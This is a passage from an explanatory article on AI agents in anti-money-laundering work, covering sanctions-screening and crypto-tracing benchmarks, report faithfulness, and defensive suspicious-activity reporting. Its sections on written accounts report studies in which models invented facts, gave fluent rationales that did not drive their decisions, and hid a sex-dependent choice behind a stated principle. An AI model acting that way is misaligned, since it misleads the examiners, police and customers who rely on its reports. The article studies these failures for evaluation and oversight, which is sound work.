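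Because of the bug, the scoring counted 21 customers as misses for the rule, which had followed the policy by closing their alerts. It also credited the models with successes for escalating nearly all of these customers, which broke the policy. Without the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent, and no model passed. For the worst model, the data were consistent with a gap of 3.2 points.

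These 21 customers were the sanctioned people in the test's fictional data, so the models' decisions about them were factually correct but violated the policy. Huyut gives the policy priority in deciding what counts as an error, which seems correct here. The test included no innocent namesakes born within days of a sanctioned person, since every namesake's birth date was at least five years off. A model that ignored a 12-day difference therefore faced almost no penalty.

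The bug also shows how easily a faulty answer key can go unnoticed. Two faulty records in the pilot had already given the rule a miss rate of 1.8 percent, which Huyut did not investigate. The bug came to light only because the test included a rule that could not make mistakes. No such rule exists for the messier decisions in L1 AML Bench. To find out whether its answer key was right, someone would have to reread the 24 cases that every model failed.

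Each model had its own way of missing people:

- DeepSeek misread dates. Of its 21 misses, 20 involved a small date error that the policy told it to tolerate, and it usually called the error a conflict.
- Gemma misjudged names. In 11 of its 17 misses it decided that a name with a typing error or a different word order was a different name.
- Qwen contradicted itself. In 17 of its 24 misses it correctly found that the name and date were compatible with the list, and then closed the alert anyway.

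These errors need different fixes. A bank could catch Qwen's contradictions automatically by comparing the model's decision with its stated findings. The models compared dates correctly about 98 percent of the time, but ordinary software can do this without errors. Huyut suggests letting software check the date and a model judge only the name, but did not test this combination.

True matches to sanctions lists are so rare that a bank would be unlikely to notice if its agent missed 2 percent of them. A bank with five sanctioned customers would have only about a one in ten chance of missing any of them, but a single miss is a breach of sanctions law.

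The test used invented customers and fairly small models, and Huyut turned off the models' extended reasoning. Larger models might do better.

### The people who never trigger an alert

The biggest losses in Huyut's test came from the name-matching software, which missed some sanctioned people before any model was involved. The software gave each pair of names a similarity score and raised an alert at 85 or above. It found every sanctioned person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic-origin name had a Turkish spelling.

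The software can miss Arabic names in Turkish spelling because it compares letters. The list may contain "Abd al-Rahman", while a Turkish bank would record the same man as "Abdurrahman". A person who knows both conventions would recognize the name, but the software has to match one word against several, with different letters in the middle. The same problem affected Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling less severely, and the software found 90.5 percent of them.

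The software failed to raise an alert on 83 of the 1,200 sanctioned people, and 62 of those 83 had Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Each model missed 17 to 25 of the people who did trigger an alert, so even a perfect agent would have prevented less than a quarter of all the misses.

Huyut then added embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that software can look for names with similar numbers. This raised the share found from 69 to 74 percent for the Arabic-origin names and from 90.5 to 96 percent for the Cyrillic ones. The share missed fell proportionally more for the Cyrillic names, which the list often includes in their original script. A bank could also find more names by lowering the threshold of 85, but it would then get more alerts on innocent people with similar names.

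### Evidence that agents find and then drop

In Huyut's test, the models were given all the relevant facts, but a real investigating agent has to find them. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this search on 24 cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025, most of them thefts. The records contain 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum, a public ledger that shows every transfer but not who owns the accounts.

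The agent starts with a few transfers that investigators already know about. It can look up an account's payments, search for transfers and check whether somebody swapped one currency for another. It has up to 50 rounds and decides which accounts to follow and when to stop. It then submits a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the laundering. Fu and colleagues compared these lists with labels from earlier research on the same incidents.

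Precision is the share of submitted transfers that the labels confirm. Recall is the share of labelled transfers that the agent submitted. Because the agent is supposed to submit only transfers it has seen, recall splits neatly into two parts:

$$\text{recall} = \text{share of relevant transfers seen} \times \text{share of those kept}$$

This separates evidence that the agent never found from evidence that it found and left out. Running on GPT-6 Astra, the agent averaged 81 percent precision and 60 percent recall, but the individual cases failed in very different ways:

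| Case | Relevant transfers | Seen | Kept, of those seen | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 17% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 45% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 57% | 0.4% | 85% |

In the largest cases, the agent saw very little of the evidence. It stopped work on the Upbit case after 34 of its 50 rounds, having seen less than 1 percent of the relevant transfers. The average recall of 60 percent doesn't reflect this, because it gives a theft with 20 relevant transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Across all 24 cases, the agent recovered about 12,000 of 691,539 relevant transfers, or less than 2 percent. This is partly an effect of the format, since no investigator would list 400,000 transfers one at a time. Finding the main accounts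 would usually be enough, but the agent also recovered fewer than 3 percent of the relevant accounts in the Upbit case.

The agent failed most clearly on BadgerDAO. It saw all 189 relevant transfers but submitted six, and the only correct one was the clue it had started with.

In ATO, the agent made the opposite error and submitted 333 of the 334 transfers in the file. It achieved perfect recall, but it also linked the incident to about 280 accounts that are not labelled as part of it. Some of the owners may have been involved anyway, but a bank that acted on such a list could freeze the money of hundreds of people who had nothing to do with a theft.

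Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw 193 transfers labelled as part of the laundering but left them out. Of these, 192 had a value of zero, so an investigator following the money could sensibly ignore them. In the Vulcan Forged case, the agent was marked wrong for leaving out some payments that it could not confirm were linked to the theft, because the stolen money had mixed with other funds.

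Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran four models on three smaller cases. Of the relevant transfers that the models failed to submit, 97.6 percent had appeared in their search results. In one case, many of these transfers were again zero-value or took place before the theft.

Models also vary a lot in how many relevant transfers they keep. On Bybit, GPT-6 Astra kept 52 percent of the relevant transfers it saw, while three models from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 series kept less than 5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had seen slightly more relevant transfers than Astra. Fu and colleagues recommend giving the agent a permanent record of its evidence, because the system shortens earlier text to make room during a long investigation, and details can disappear.

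### Missing evidence or poor judgement

If Marta's agent closes her alert wrongly, it may never have looked up the person who received her wires. It may have found the smuggling conviction and lost track of it, or considered the conviction and given it too little weight. The tests differ in which of these failures they can reveal:

| Test | Source of the answer key | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
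| L1 AML Bench | Analysts' decisions and a standard for the record | Whether the analysts were right |
| Sanctions screening | The invented customers' true identities | Searching for evidence |
| Cryptocurrency tracing | Labels from earlier research | Wrong escalations, since every case is a real incident |
| FinCrimeBench | Experts' written answers | Searching for evidence that the scenario leaves out |
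| Bad press about businesses | Experts' findings, plus confirmed extra ones | Decisions about transactions |

Most of the evidence suggests that wrong alert decisions come from errors of judgement. In L1 AML Bench, judgement errors caused at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions for 11 of the 14 models, and errors in the data caused fewer. Will Lawrence, Bretton AI's chief executive, says that models "can identify warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion".

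Ahn and colleagues examined wrong flags on businesses and found that every one cited a real source. In 69 percent of them, the agent had found something true but minor, such as an old story or an allegation that never led to anything. Only 1.5 percent came from confusing one business with another.

Ahn and colleagues checked three agents for consistency on 47 businesses and found that they gave the same verdicts across repeated runs 71 to 83 percent of the time. In one case, an agent investigated an oilfield services company in Kansas three times with identical instructions. It found the same settled employment discrimination lawsuit each time, but flagged the company once and cleared it twice. Changing one sentence of the instructions also raised one model's accuracy score from 77 to 87 percent. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent, but whether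 an innocent customer is flagged could still depend on which run they get.

However, tests like these probably understate the problem of missing evidence. An evaluator can find a bad inference by reading the agent's write-up, but can't tell that the agent missed a record without knowing that the record exists. Fu and colleagues could measure how often missing evidence caused failures only because they had the complete ledger, and in their largest cases it was by far the main cause. It may also explain the 13 percent pass rate on L1 AML Bench cases with ten or more counterparties, since the agent has to look up each one.

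Missing evidence also biases agents towards closing alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied agents that review cybersecurity alerts, which is similar work. When their searches returned no records, the agents often dismissed real attacks, apparently taking the lack of records as a sign that nothing was wrong. An agent investigating money laundering could easily make the same mistake with a foreign company that does not appear in any register it can search.

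Better retrieval helps agents make the right decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports results on money-laundering alerts that are consistent with models deciding better when they have to ground their reasons in retrieved evidence. The cybersecurity researchers ran an improved agent on 1,247 alerts. It retrieved at least one record before every final decision on a real attack, and it missed only seven attacks. In four of those seven, some of its searches had returned nothing. On average it ran 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The same imbalance would make sense for Marta, because one unexplained wire is enough to escalate her case, while closing it properly means checking both the wires and the cash.

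## Whether the agent's written account can be trusted

An agent can make the right decision about an alert and still write it up badly, as the models in L1 AML Bench often did. A defensible record needs accurate facts and reasons that an examiner can check. Four faults can undermine such a record, and invented excerpts from a report on Marta show how they differ.

The agent may invent a fact:

> Branch staff asked the customer about the deposits on 24 October. She refused to say where the cash came from.

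Nobody at the branch asked Marta anything. No document contradicts these sentences, so a checker has to notice that no document supports them.

It may get a number or a date wrong:

> When she opened the account, the customer told the bank to expect $1,500 in cash a month. She deposited $33,300 in the second half of October.

Marta had said she expected deposits of $15,000, but the agent wrote $1,500. The error makes her deposits look like 22 times the expected amount instead of about twice, though anyone who opens her customer file can find it.

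It may omit an innocent explanation:

> The customer's cash deposits in October were more than double the monthly amount she told the bank to expect. In the same period she wired $12,500 to an individual abroad.

Both sentences are true. The agent had also seen that her cash deposits jump every October, and left that out.

Finally, it may give a fluent rationale that did not drive the decision:

> The customer's cash deposits exceed her expected activity. The bank recommends a report on this basis.

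Suppose the agent escalated the alert only because the person who received the wires has the same name as a convicted smuggler. The excerpt is then accurate but unfaithful, because a faithful explanation gives the reasons the decision depended on. Comparing the excerpt with the file won't reveal this. The bank would have to run the agent again without the news story about the smuggler and see whether it still escalates.

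An unfaithful rationale is different from one that contradicts the decision. A reader can spot a contradiction, like Qwen's in Huyut's sanctions test, by comparing the rationale with the decision. *RFEval* (2026), a test of models' reasoning, counts stated reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and also influences it.

### Why mistakes in these reports are hard to correct

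If a bank sends Marta a letter with a wrong figure in it, she can complain. She never sees a SAR, so the one person who knows that nobody questioned her on 24 October can't correct it. The investigator who checks the draft usually knows only what is in the file.

Police may then rely on the text. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that when language models help police to prepare witness statements, additions or omissions could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one. Spotting these errors depends partly on the memory of the people who were at the interview. A witness can at least read the statement and object, but Marta does not see the agent's report, and the refusal it invented could make her look evasive to a detective who has never met her. If she is a launderer, a report that omits the wires gives the police less reason to investigate her.

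### How often models write unsupported claims

Some evidence comes from phone forensics, where reports also go to investigators. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models each write a report on each of two phones. They split the six reports into 612 claims and compared each claim with evidence that people had reviewed.

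The evidence did not support 163 of the claims but contradicted only four, so a checker who looks only for conflicts with the file would miss most of the unsupported claims. For one phone, every model reported all 27 facts that belonged in the report, but the share of required citations that were valid still ranged from 168 of 189 for Gemini to none of 135 for Llama.

The other phone contained nothing that counted as a finding under the study's rules. The models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. Das and colleagues designed this case as a stress test, and six reports are a small sample. But a bank's agent is in a similar position when it is told to draft a SAR from a file with little suspicious activity in it.

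### Co-Investigator AI

Naik and colleagues saw similar fabrications when they gave raw money-laundering cases to older general-purpose models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but when a case had several suspects and a long transaction history, the models made up conversations and transactions even when their instructions forbade additions. Correcting these drafts used up all the time saved.

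Their system, Co-Investigator AI, divides the work:

1. Software turns the alert, transactions and customer records into structured summaries.
2. A privacy layer, built on a small language model, masks names and other confidential details before any text goes to an outside model. It restores them in the draft that the investigator reads.
3. A crime-type agent uses statistical models to rank the likely offences.
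4. A planning agent starts the specialist agents that the case needs. There are seven of these, covering subjects such as payment speed, risky countries and disputed charges. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists.
5. A drafting agent writes the narrative.
6. An automated judge compares names, amounts and dates with the source data, and checks that the draft reflects the specialists' findings.
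7. A human investigator edits the result.

The privacy layer limits what the model's supplier learns about customers, but it does not make the report more accurate. It could add an error by restoring the wrong name, and Naik and colleagues do not publish an error rate for it.

The judge should be good at catching wrong amounts. It can also check whether the draft omits a risky country by comparing it with a specialist's finding. It is less likely to catch a missing innocent explanation, such as costume shops being busy in October, because all seven specialists look for signs of crime and none has the job of finding such explanations.

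Six investigators from one financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The paper does not give the number of cases. The average score was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, which is almost exactly the middle of the scale. Naik and colleagues divide these scores by five and present them as "70%" for completeness and a time saving of "61%", although nobody timed the work. On this conversion, a draft with the lowest possible score would still count as saving 20 percent of the time. The "100%" for detecting unusual locations means that the average rating was 5, although the paper describes it as perfect accuracy.

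Naik and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare drafts with investigators' reports. They describe the scores as high but don't publish them. A draft would also score better for leaving out an innocent explanation if the investigator had left it out too. Nobody has shown that the system prevents invented claims, that its judge catches the ones that get through, or that investigators finish sooner.

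### Automated judges and missing facts

There is good evidence from medicine that automated judges struggle with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 flawed copies of medical consultation notes, removing a fact from 298 and adding or altering one in the other 202. A judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored both the flawed note and the correct one.

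On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling flawed accounts from sound ones when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge with no text to examine. Rewording the judge's instructions or taking votes did not help much.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. The more sensitive of two such methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. It flagged 37 percent of them, along with 6 percent of the correct notes.

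This would be harder for a bank because a consultation has one transcript, while Marta's file may contain years of statements, and somebody has to decide which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector that learned which facts matter from summaries clinicians wrote before language models were common. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians considered meaningful. A bank could train a similar detector on its old SARs. But if its investigators rarely wrote down innocent explanations, the detector would learn not to flag reports that omit them.

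### Evidence contracts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* takes a stricter approach, in which the model has to fill in a fixed form and cite evidence for what it writes. This is an evidence contract. For Marta's alert it would work like this:

1. Software collects a small bundle of evidence from the bank's policies, her customer file, the alert, her transactions and similar past cases. Each item gets an identifier, such as T1 for the $8,400 deposit.
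2. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and gives its confidence and reasons. Every paragraph must cite at least one identifier.
3. The model lists supporting evidence separately from evidence that is contradictory or missing. If it recommends escalation, her earlier Octobers count as contradictory evidence, and the purpose of the wires is missing.
4. A checking program rejects identifiers that don't exist and figures or dates that don't match the evidence. It tells the model what is wrong, and the model tries again.
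5. Counterfactual checks change a fact and run the model again. If the model says that it escalated because of the cash deposits, the check can remove them and see whether the recommendation changes. Another version deletes a cited document to see whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasons.

The researchers call a citation "decorative" if the model does not really depend on it. They compared the full method with older software and with simpler uses of language models:

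| Method | Precision | Recall | Citations that exist | Sentences supported | Passed the deletion test | Wrong figures or dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | – | – | – | – |
| Scoring model | 42% | 66% | – | – | – | – |
| Scoring model using payment networks | 46% | 71% | – | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% | 39% | 11% |
| With retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 57% | 6% |
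| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% | 76% | 3% |

Precision and recall here refer to alerts the method escalated. The language model alone did worse than both scoring models, partly because it saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions. Retrieving evidence accounts for most of the improvement in citations. The counterfactual checks matter most for the deletion test, but the full system also uses such checks to filter its own output, so part of the gain on that test follows from the system's design. The full system still failed the test about a quarter of the time.

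In this table, a sentence counts as supported as long as the cited evidence contains the names and figures it mentions. "Marta split $33,300 into four deposits to avoid a report" could pass, even though a bank statement can't show what she intended.

An agent can cite real transaction identifiers and still report the wrong figures. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for programmers, includes a test that changes a cash total to $50,000 but keeps the real transaction identifiers. The checking program catches the change because it adds up the transactions itself, but it does this only for the structured analysis. For the SAR narrative, it checks that the identifiers exist and leaves a human reviewer to confirm that they support the text.

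The results in the table come from synthetic data. One set of transactions imitates the records of a real bank, Spar Nord, and the other comes from a simulator. Software also wrote the notes on past cases. No investigator read the explanations, and the researchers do not name the language models they used. Synthetic customers are also unlikely to have reasons for their transactions as specific as a Halloween rush, so the tests are little help in judging whether a model would weigh such evidence properly. The tests cover the first decision on an alert but not the drafting of a SAR.

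### Finding out which reasons mattered

Counterfactual checks are the best available test for an unfaithful explanation, but they can be wrong in both directions. If Marta's cash and her wires would each justify escalation, removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so the check would wrongly suggest that the explanation was unfaithful even though both reasons are genuine. Ahn and colleagues found that agents sometimes change their verdict between identical runs, so a chance change after a fact is removed could make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. A bank would need to repeat each check and remove some facts together.

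The checks in the evidence contract also start from the reasons the model gives. If the smuggling story drove the decision but the model cited the deposits instead, the check would remove the deposits and find that the agent still escalated. That would show that something is wrong with the explanation, but not that the story was the cause. To find that out, the bank would have to remove evidence that the model read but didn't cite.

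Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a broader test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the gain is

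$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. An observer who goes from 70 to 79 percent accuracy has gained 30 percent.

The explanations helped observers make predictions about every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited the principle of avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A bank examiner who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex had mattered.

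Telling the agent to explain itself better may not fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting models brought their explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful. A draft that reads like the work of an experienced investigator may therefore be a worse guide to how the agent reached its decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns of "a fabricated paper trail" and rewards models during training for mentioning the factors that influenced their decisions and leaving out those that did not.

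A faithful explanation would also matter to customers. Huyut notes that from July 2027, EU rules will let customers obtain an explanation of certain automated decisions and challenge them. If the bank refused Marta an account because of the smuggler's name but told her the problem was cash, she would bring her Halloween sales figures and still be refused.

### A misleading report in which every sentence is true

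Suppose the agent passes every check on its citations and writes this:

> The customer deposited $33,300 in cash in the second half of October, and each deposit was below the $10,000 reporting threshold (T1–T4). The total was more than double the monthly amount she had told the bank to expect (K1). In the same period she wired $12,500 to an individual abroad (T5, T6). A person with the recipient's name has served a prison sentence for smuggling (N1).

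Every sentence is true and has a valid citation. But a police officer would probably conclude that Marta was sending drug money to a smuggler, because the agent left out that she sells costumes, that her cash rises every October and that dozens of people share the recipient's name. The agent could mislead in Marta's favour just as easily by describing the shop and the earlier Octobers and omitting the wires.

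So an account can cite a source for every claim and still be unfair. The citations let a reader check what the agent included, but the unfairness here lies in which facts it selected. Another model might not notice this. In *MisleadQA* (2026), true information that did not apply to the question led models to a specific wrong answer on an average of 29 percent of the items they had answered correctly without it, though one of the six models was misled far more often than the others. *RCMN* (2026) found that models were much less reliable at identifying how a public message misleads when this depended on missing information or a changed context.

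Some methods of grounding a report do not address which facts it leaves out. *SCAFDS* (2026) describes a system that allows a claim of suspicion into a suspicious activity report (SAR) only if the transaction or relationship it cites contributed enough to the fraud detector's score. This ties the narrative to what the detector used, which should make it more faithful, but the rule does not require the report to mention facts that lowered the score.

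The evidence contract does better because it asks for contradictory evidence, but the model still chooses what to list. A bank could make this requirement harder to evade by having a separate program or investigator list the important facts in the file before reading the draft, then check whether the draft addresses each one. This check would fit the US test for reporting an unusual transaction, which depends on whether the bank knows of a reasonable explanation. The narrative should say which explanations the bank considered and why it rejected them. A report on Marta should therefore discuss both Halloween and the wires. It would still omit the seamstress's invoices, because they are in Marta's shop and not in the bank's file.

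## What happens when suspicion reports become cheap to write

When an agent can draft a SAR in minutes, a bank that is unsure about a customer has little reason not to file one. Regulators already worry about defensive reporting, where banks file reports to protect themselves from blame rather than because the suspicion is useful.

One way to identify defensive reporting is to ask whether the bank would still report Marta if nobody could punish it for staying silent. If not, the report is defensive. An over-cautious investigator would still file, because they think her deposits are worth police time. The bank can correct that investigator by showing them which reports the police used, but this doesn't work for defensive reporting, since the person filing already doubts that the report is useful.

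A report based on thin evidence can still be worth filing. In one case in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025), a firm suspected that a business customer was not trading, because the activity on its account did not fit its business model. The firm asked the UK's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) for consent to pay out the balance and end the relationship. The FIU refused and alerted investigators, who traced the money to invoice fraud.

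These three kinds of report could all be worded the same way. An agent does not fear blame, but its instructions can still make it report defensively. An examiner can at least read those instructions.

### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts worked out where this incentive leads. The model of Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, takes its name from the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a real wolf. It is a game between a bank and the authorities:

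1. A transaction is either laundering or legitimate, and neither side knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for an investigation. If it does, it ends up with a strong or a weak suspicion, which is usually a good guide but sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The authorities see whether there is a report, but not how strong the suspicion was. They decide how hard to investigate.
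5. If they find laundering that the bank did not report, they fine it. They never fine it for reporting an honest customer.

A bank with only a weak suspicion will report it anyway if

$$c < q \times I \times F$$

where $c$ is the cost of a report, $q$ is the chance that a weakly suspicious transaction is laundering, $I$ is the chance that the authorities discover unreported laundering, and $F$ is the fine. The right-hand side is the fine the bank can expect, on average, for staying silent.

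Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 100 concern launderers. Its investigations correctly classify 90 percent of the alerts about launderers as strong suspicions and 90 percent of the rest as weak ones. The bank then has 1,080 strong suspicions, of which 90 concern launderers (1 in 12), and 8,920 weak ones, of which 10 do (1 in 892). The authorities discover one in ten unreported launderers and fine the bank $500,000 each time. Closing an alert without reporting it therefore costs the bank an expected $4,167 if the suspicion is strong and $56 if it is weak.

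If a report costs $100 in staff time, the bank reports only its strong suspicions. If an agent cuts the cost to $1, the bank saves money by reporting all 10,000 alerts. If the police can investigate 500 reports and pick them at random, they would find about 42 launderers in the first case and about 5 in the second, which is no better than picking from the bank's alerts at random.

Doubling the fine would have the same effect even without an agent, because the expected cost of closing a weak alert would rise to $112. In the model, as fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase, then fall back to their original level.

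### Why lower fines may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to lower the fine, but the fine also has to be high enough to make the bank investigate in the first place. Suppose it costs $30 to investigate an alert. With the same hypothetical bank, the limits are:

| Cost of investigating an alert | Cost of a report | Lowest fine that makes the bank investigate and report selectively | Highest fine before it reports everything |
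|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | $45,333 | $892,000 |
| $30 | $1 | $33,453 | $8,920 |
| $0.30 | $1 | $453 | $8,920 |

In the second row, no fine works. Any fine large enough to make the bank investigate also makes it report everyone. Takáts proves that a workable fine exists only if

$$m \le \frac{(1-b)(2d-1)}{1-d}\,c$$

where $m$ is the cost of investigating, $b$ is the share of alerts that concern launderers and $d$ is the share that the investigation classifies correctly. For this bank, investigating an alert can cost at most 7.9 times as much as writing a report.

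The result therefore depends on which part of the work the agent makes cheaper. An agent that only drafts reports leads to the result in the second row, although limiting an agent to drafting looks like the most cautious way to use it. An agent that also investigates can keep the ratio the same, as in the third row, but the fine must then drop below $8,920. If the fine stays at $500,000, the bank still reports everything.

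A more accurate agent would help. If it classified 99 percent of alerts correctly, closing a weak alert would cost the bank an expected $5 instead of $56. The bank would still file on everyone if each report cost $1, but not if it cost $10.

Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and proposed charging banks a fee for each report. A $99 fee would put this bank back in the first row. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee is meant to make each extra report cost the bank something.

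### Reporting volumes so far

Takáts tested the model on US figures from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and about 45,000 a year after 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These figures fit the model, but there are so few yearly totals that they would also fit other explanations, such as prosecutors turning to terrorism after September 2001.

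Evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) estimated from inspection data that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model allows for this, because in it higher fines improve reporting up to a point. But that also makes the model hard to refute, because nobody knows how close a country is to that point.

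The latest counts show growth in the US and none in the UK. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that SAR filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025, up 8 percent. The two periods share nine months, so the filings were probably counted differently.

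The UK received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, about 85 percent of them from banks and similar firms, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) puts this at 0.6 percent fewer than the year before. These counts end in 2025, which is probably too early for agents to have had much effect.

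### What the authorities do with the reports

People who think most SARs are useless usually cite the Bank Policy Institute's 4 percent follow-up rate. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, two chairmen from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) applied that rate to the 4.8 million SARs filed in 2025, although it comes from a survey of large banks covering 2017. They also cited a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4 percent of currency transaction reports. Those are routine reports of cash transactions, so that figure doesn't show how often anyone reads a SAR.

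FinCEN, however, reports that officials searched its database of bank reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, opened about 10 percent of their cases because of a SAR. In nearly 80 percent of their cases, the main subject was linked to at least one SAR, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

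These numbers measure how many investigations involved reports, not how many reports were useful. FinCEN's figures for the FBI allow a rough estimate of the share of reports linked to investigations. Subjects of five major FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, equal to 0.4 percent of the number filed that year. Other agencies use SARs too, so the true share is higher, but it could still be small. Most users who answered FinCEN's satisfaction survey called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

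A low follow-up rate still doesn't prove that the other reports are useless, because investigators search the database years later. Suppose four other banks have each reported a small transfer to the person who received Marta's wires. None of the five reports would be worth a phone call on its own, but a detective who searched for the name in 2028 would find all of them. FinCEN also studies reports in bulk. For one analysis of suspected human smuggling, it went through 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025.

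This argument would justify keeping a record of anyone, since any record might turn out to be useful. It would help to know how many cases investigators would lose if banks stopped filing their weakest reports. The UK has tried something close to this for firms' requests for consent to handle suspect money. In 2023 it raised the threshold for these requests to £1,000. Requests fell, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to suspects, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. But such requests make up less than 7 percent of UK SARs, and one would expect to lose least by dropping those for small sums.

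### The case for cheap reports

The best reply to Takáts is that agents could make the fourth step of the model obsolete. In the model, extra reports do harm because the authorities cannot tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Takáts assumed this because a short report cannot hold everything the bank knows. An agent could attach the full evidence and state how strong the suspicion is, so the police could start with the strongest cases and leave the rest in the database. The hypothetical bank's 8,920 weak reports would then do little harm to investigations, and they would include reports on 10 launderers whom the police would otherwise never have heard of.

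Grading suspicions by strength works only if banks grade them honestly. A bank that rates a suspicion "weak" and turns out to be wrong has left a written record of its mistake, so it may prefer to rate most suspicions "medium". AI agents also write fluently about thin evidence, which makes weak cases harder to spot from the reports.

The authorities could use agents to sort the reports themselves. Unlike the bank, they can compare reports from many institutions, but they would know less about each customer. If Marta's report leaves out her transactions from earlier Octobers, an agent at FinCEN has no bank statements to check. FinCEN would also have to build and check such a system with fewer people and less money, since it lost 30 posts and $17.9 million in funding in fiscal 2026, according to Legis1.

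In the model, better sorting also makes investigation cheaper, so the authorities investigate more and discover more of the laundering that banks failed to report. Banks then expect to be fined more often, which gives them a stronger reason to report everything unless the fines are reduced.

### What FinCEN has changed since October 2025

FinCEN has been trying to get banks to file fewer useless reports. In October 2025 it published answers to common questions about SARs, and three of them affect how much banks file.

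One concerns structuring. According to AML Intelligence, the earlier guidance told banks that they must report structuring, and gave the example of a customer who splits $12,000 into two payments of $6,000. Banks now need to report it only if they have information that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Four deposits below $10,000 therefore don't by themselves require Marta's bank to report her for structuring, though it would still have to consider the unexplained wires.

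Another answer is about repeat reports. Guidance from 2012 let banks combine continuing suspicious activity into one report every 90 days, which was meant to save them work. According to LexBlog, banks came to treat this as a duty to keep reviewing and reporting the same customer, and FinCEN has now made clear that they have no such duty. This matters more with agents, because a bank could easily set one to file a report on Marta every 90 days, and repeated reports can lead the bank to close her account.

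FinCEN also told banks that they can write much less when they decide not to file. In the crying-wolf model, requiring paperwork to close a case without a report makes filing relatively cheaper. If a report costs $100 to write and a detailed justification for not filing costs $80, the bank saves only $20 by not filing. Cutting the paperwork should therefore reduce defensive reporting. An agent weakens this effect because it can write the justification, like the report, for almost nothing.

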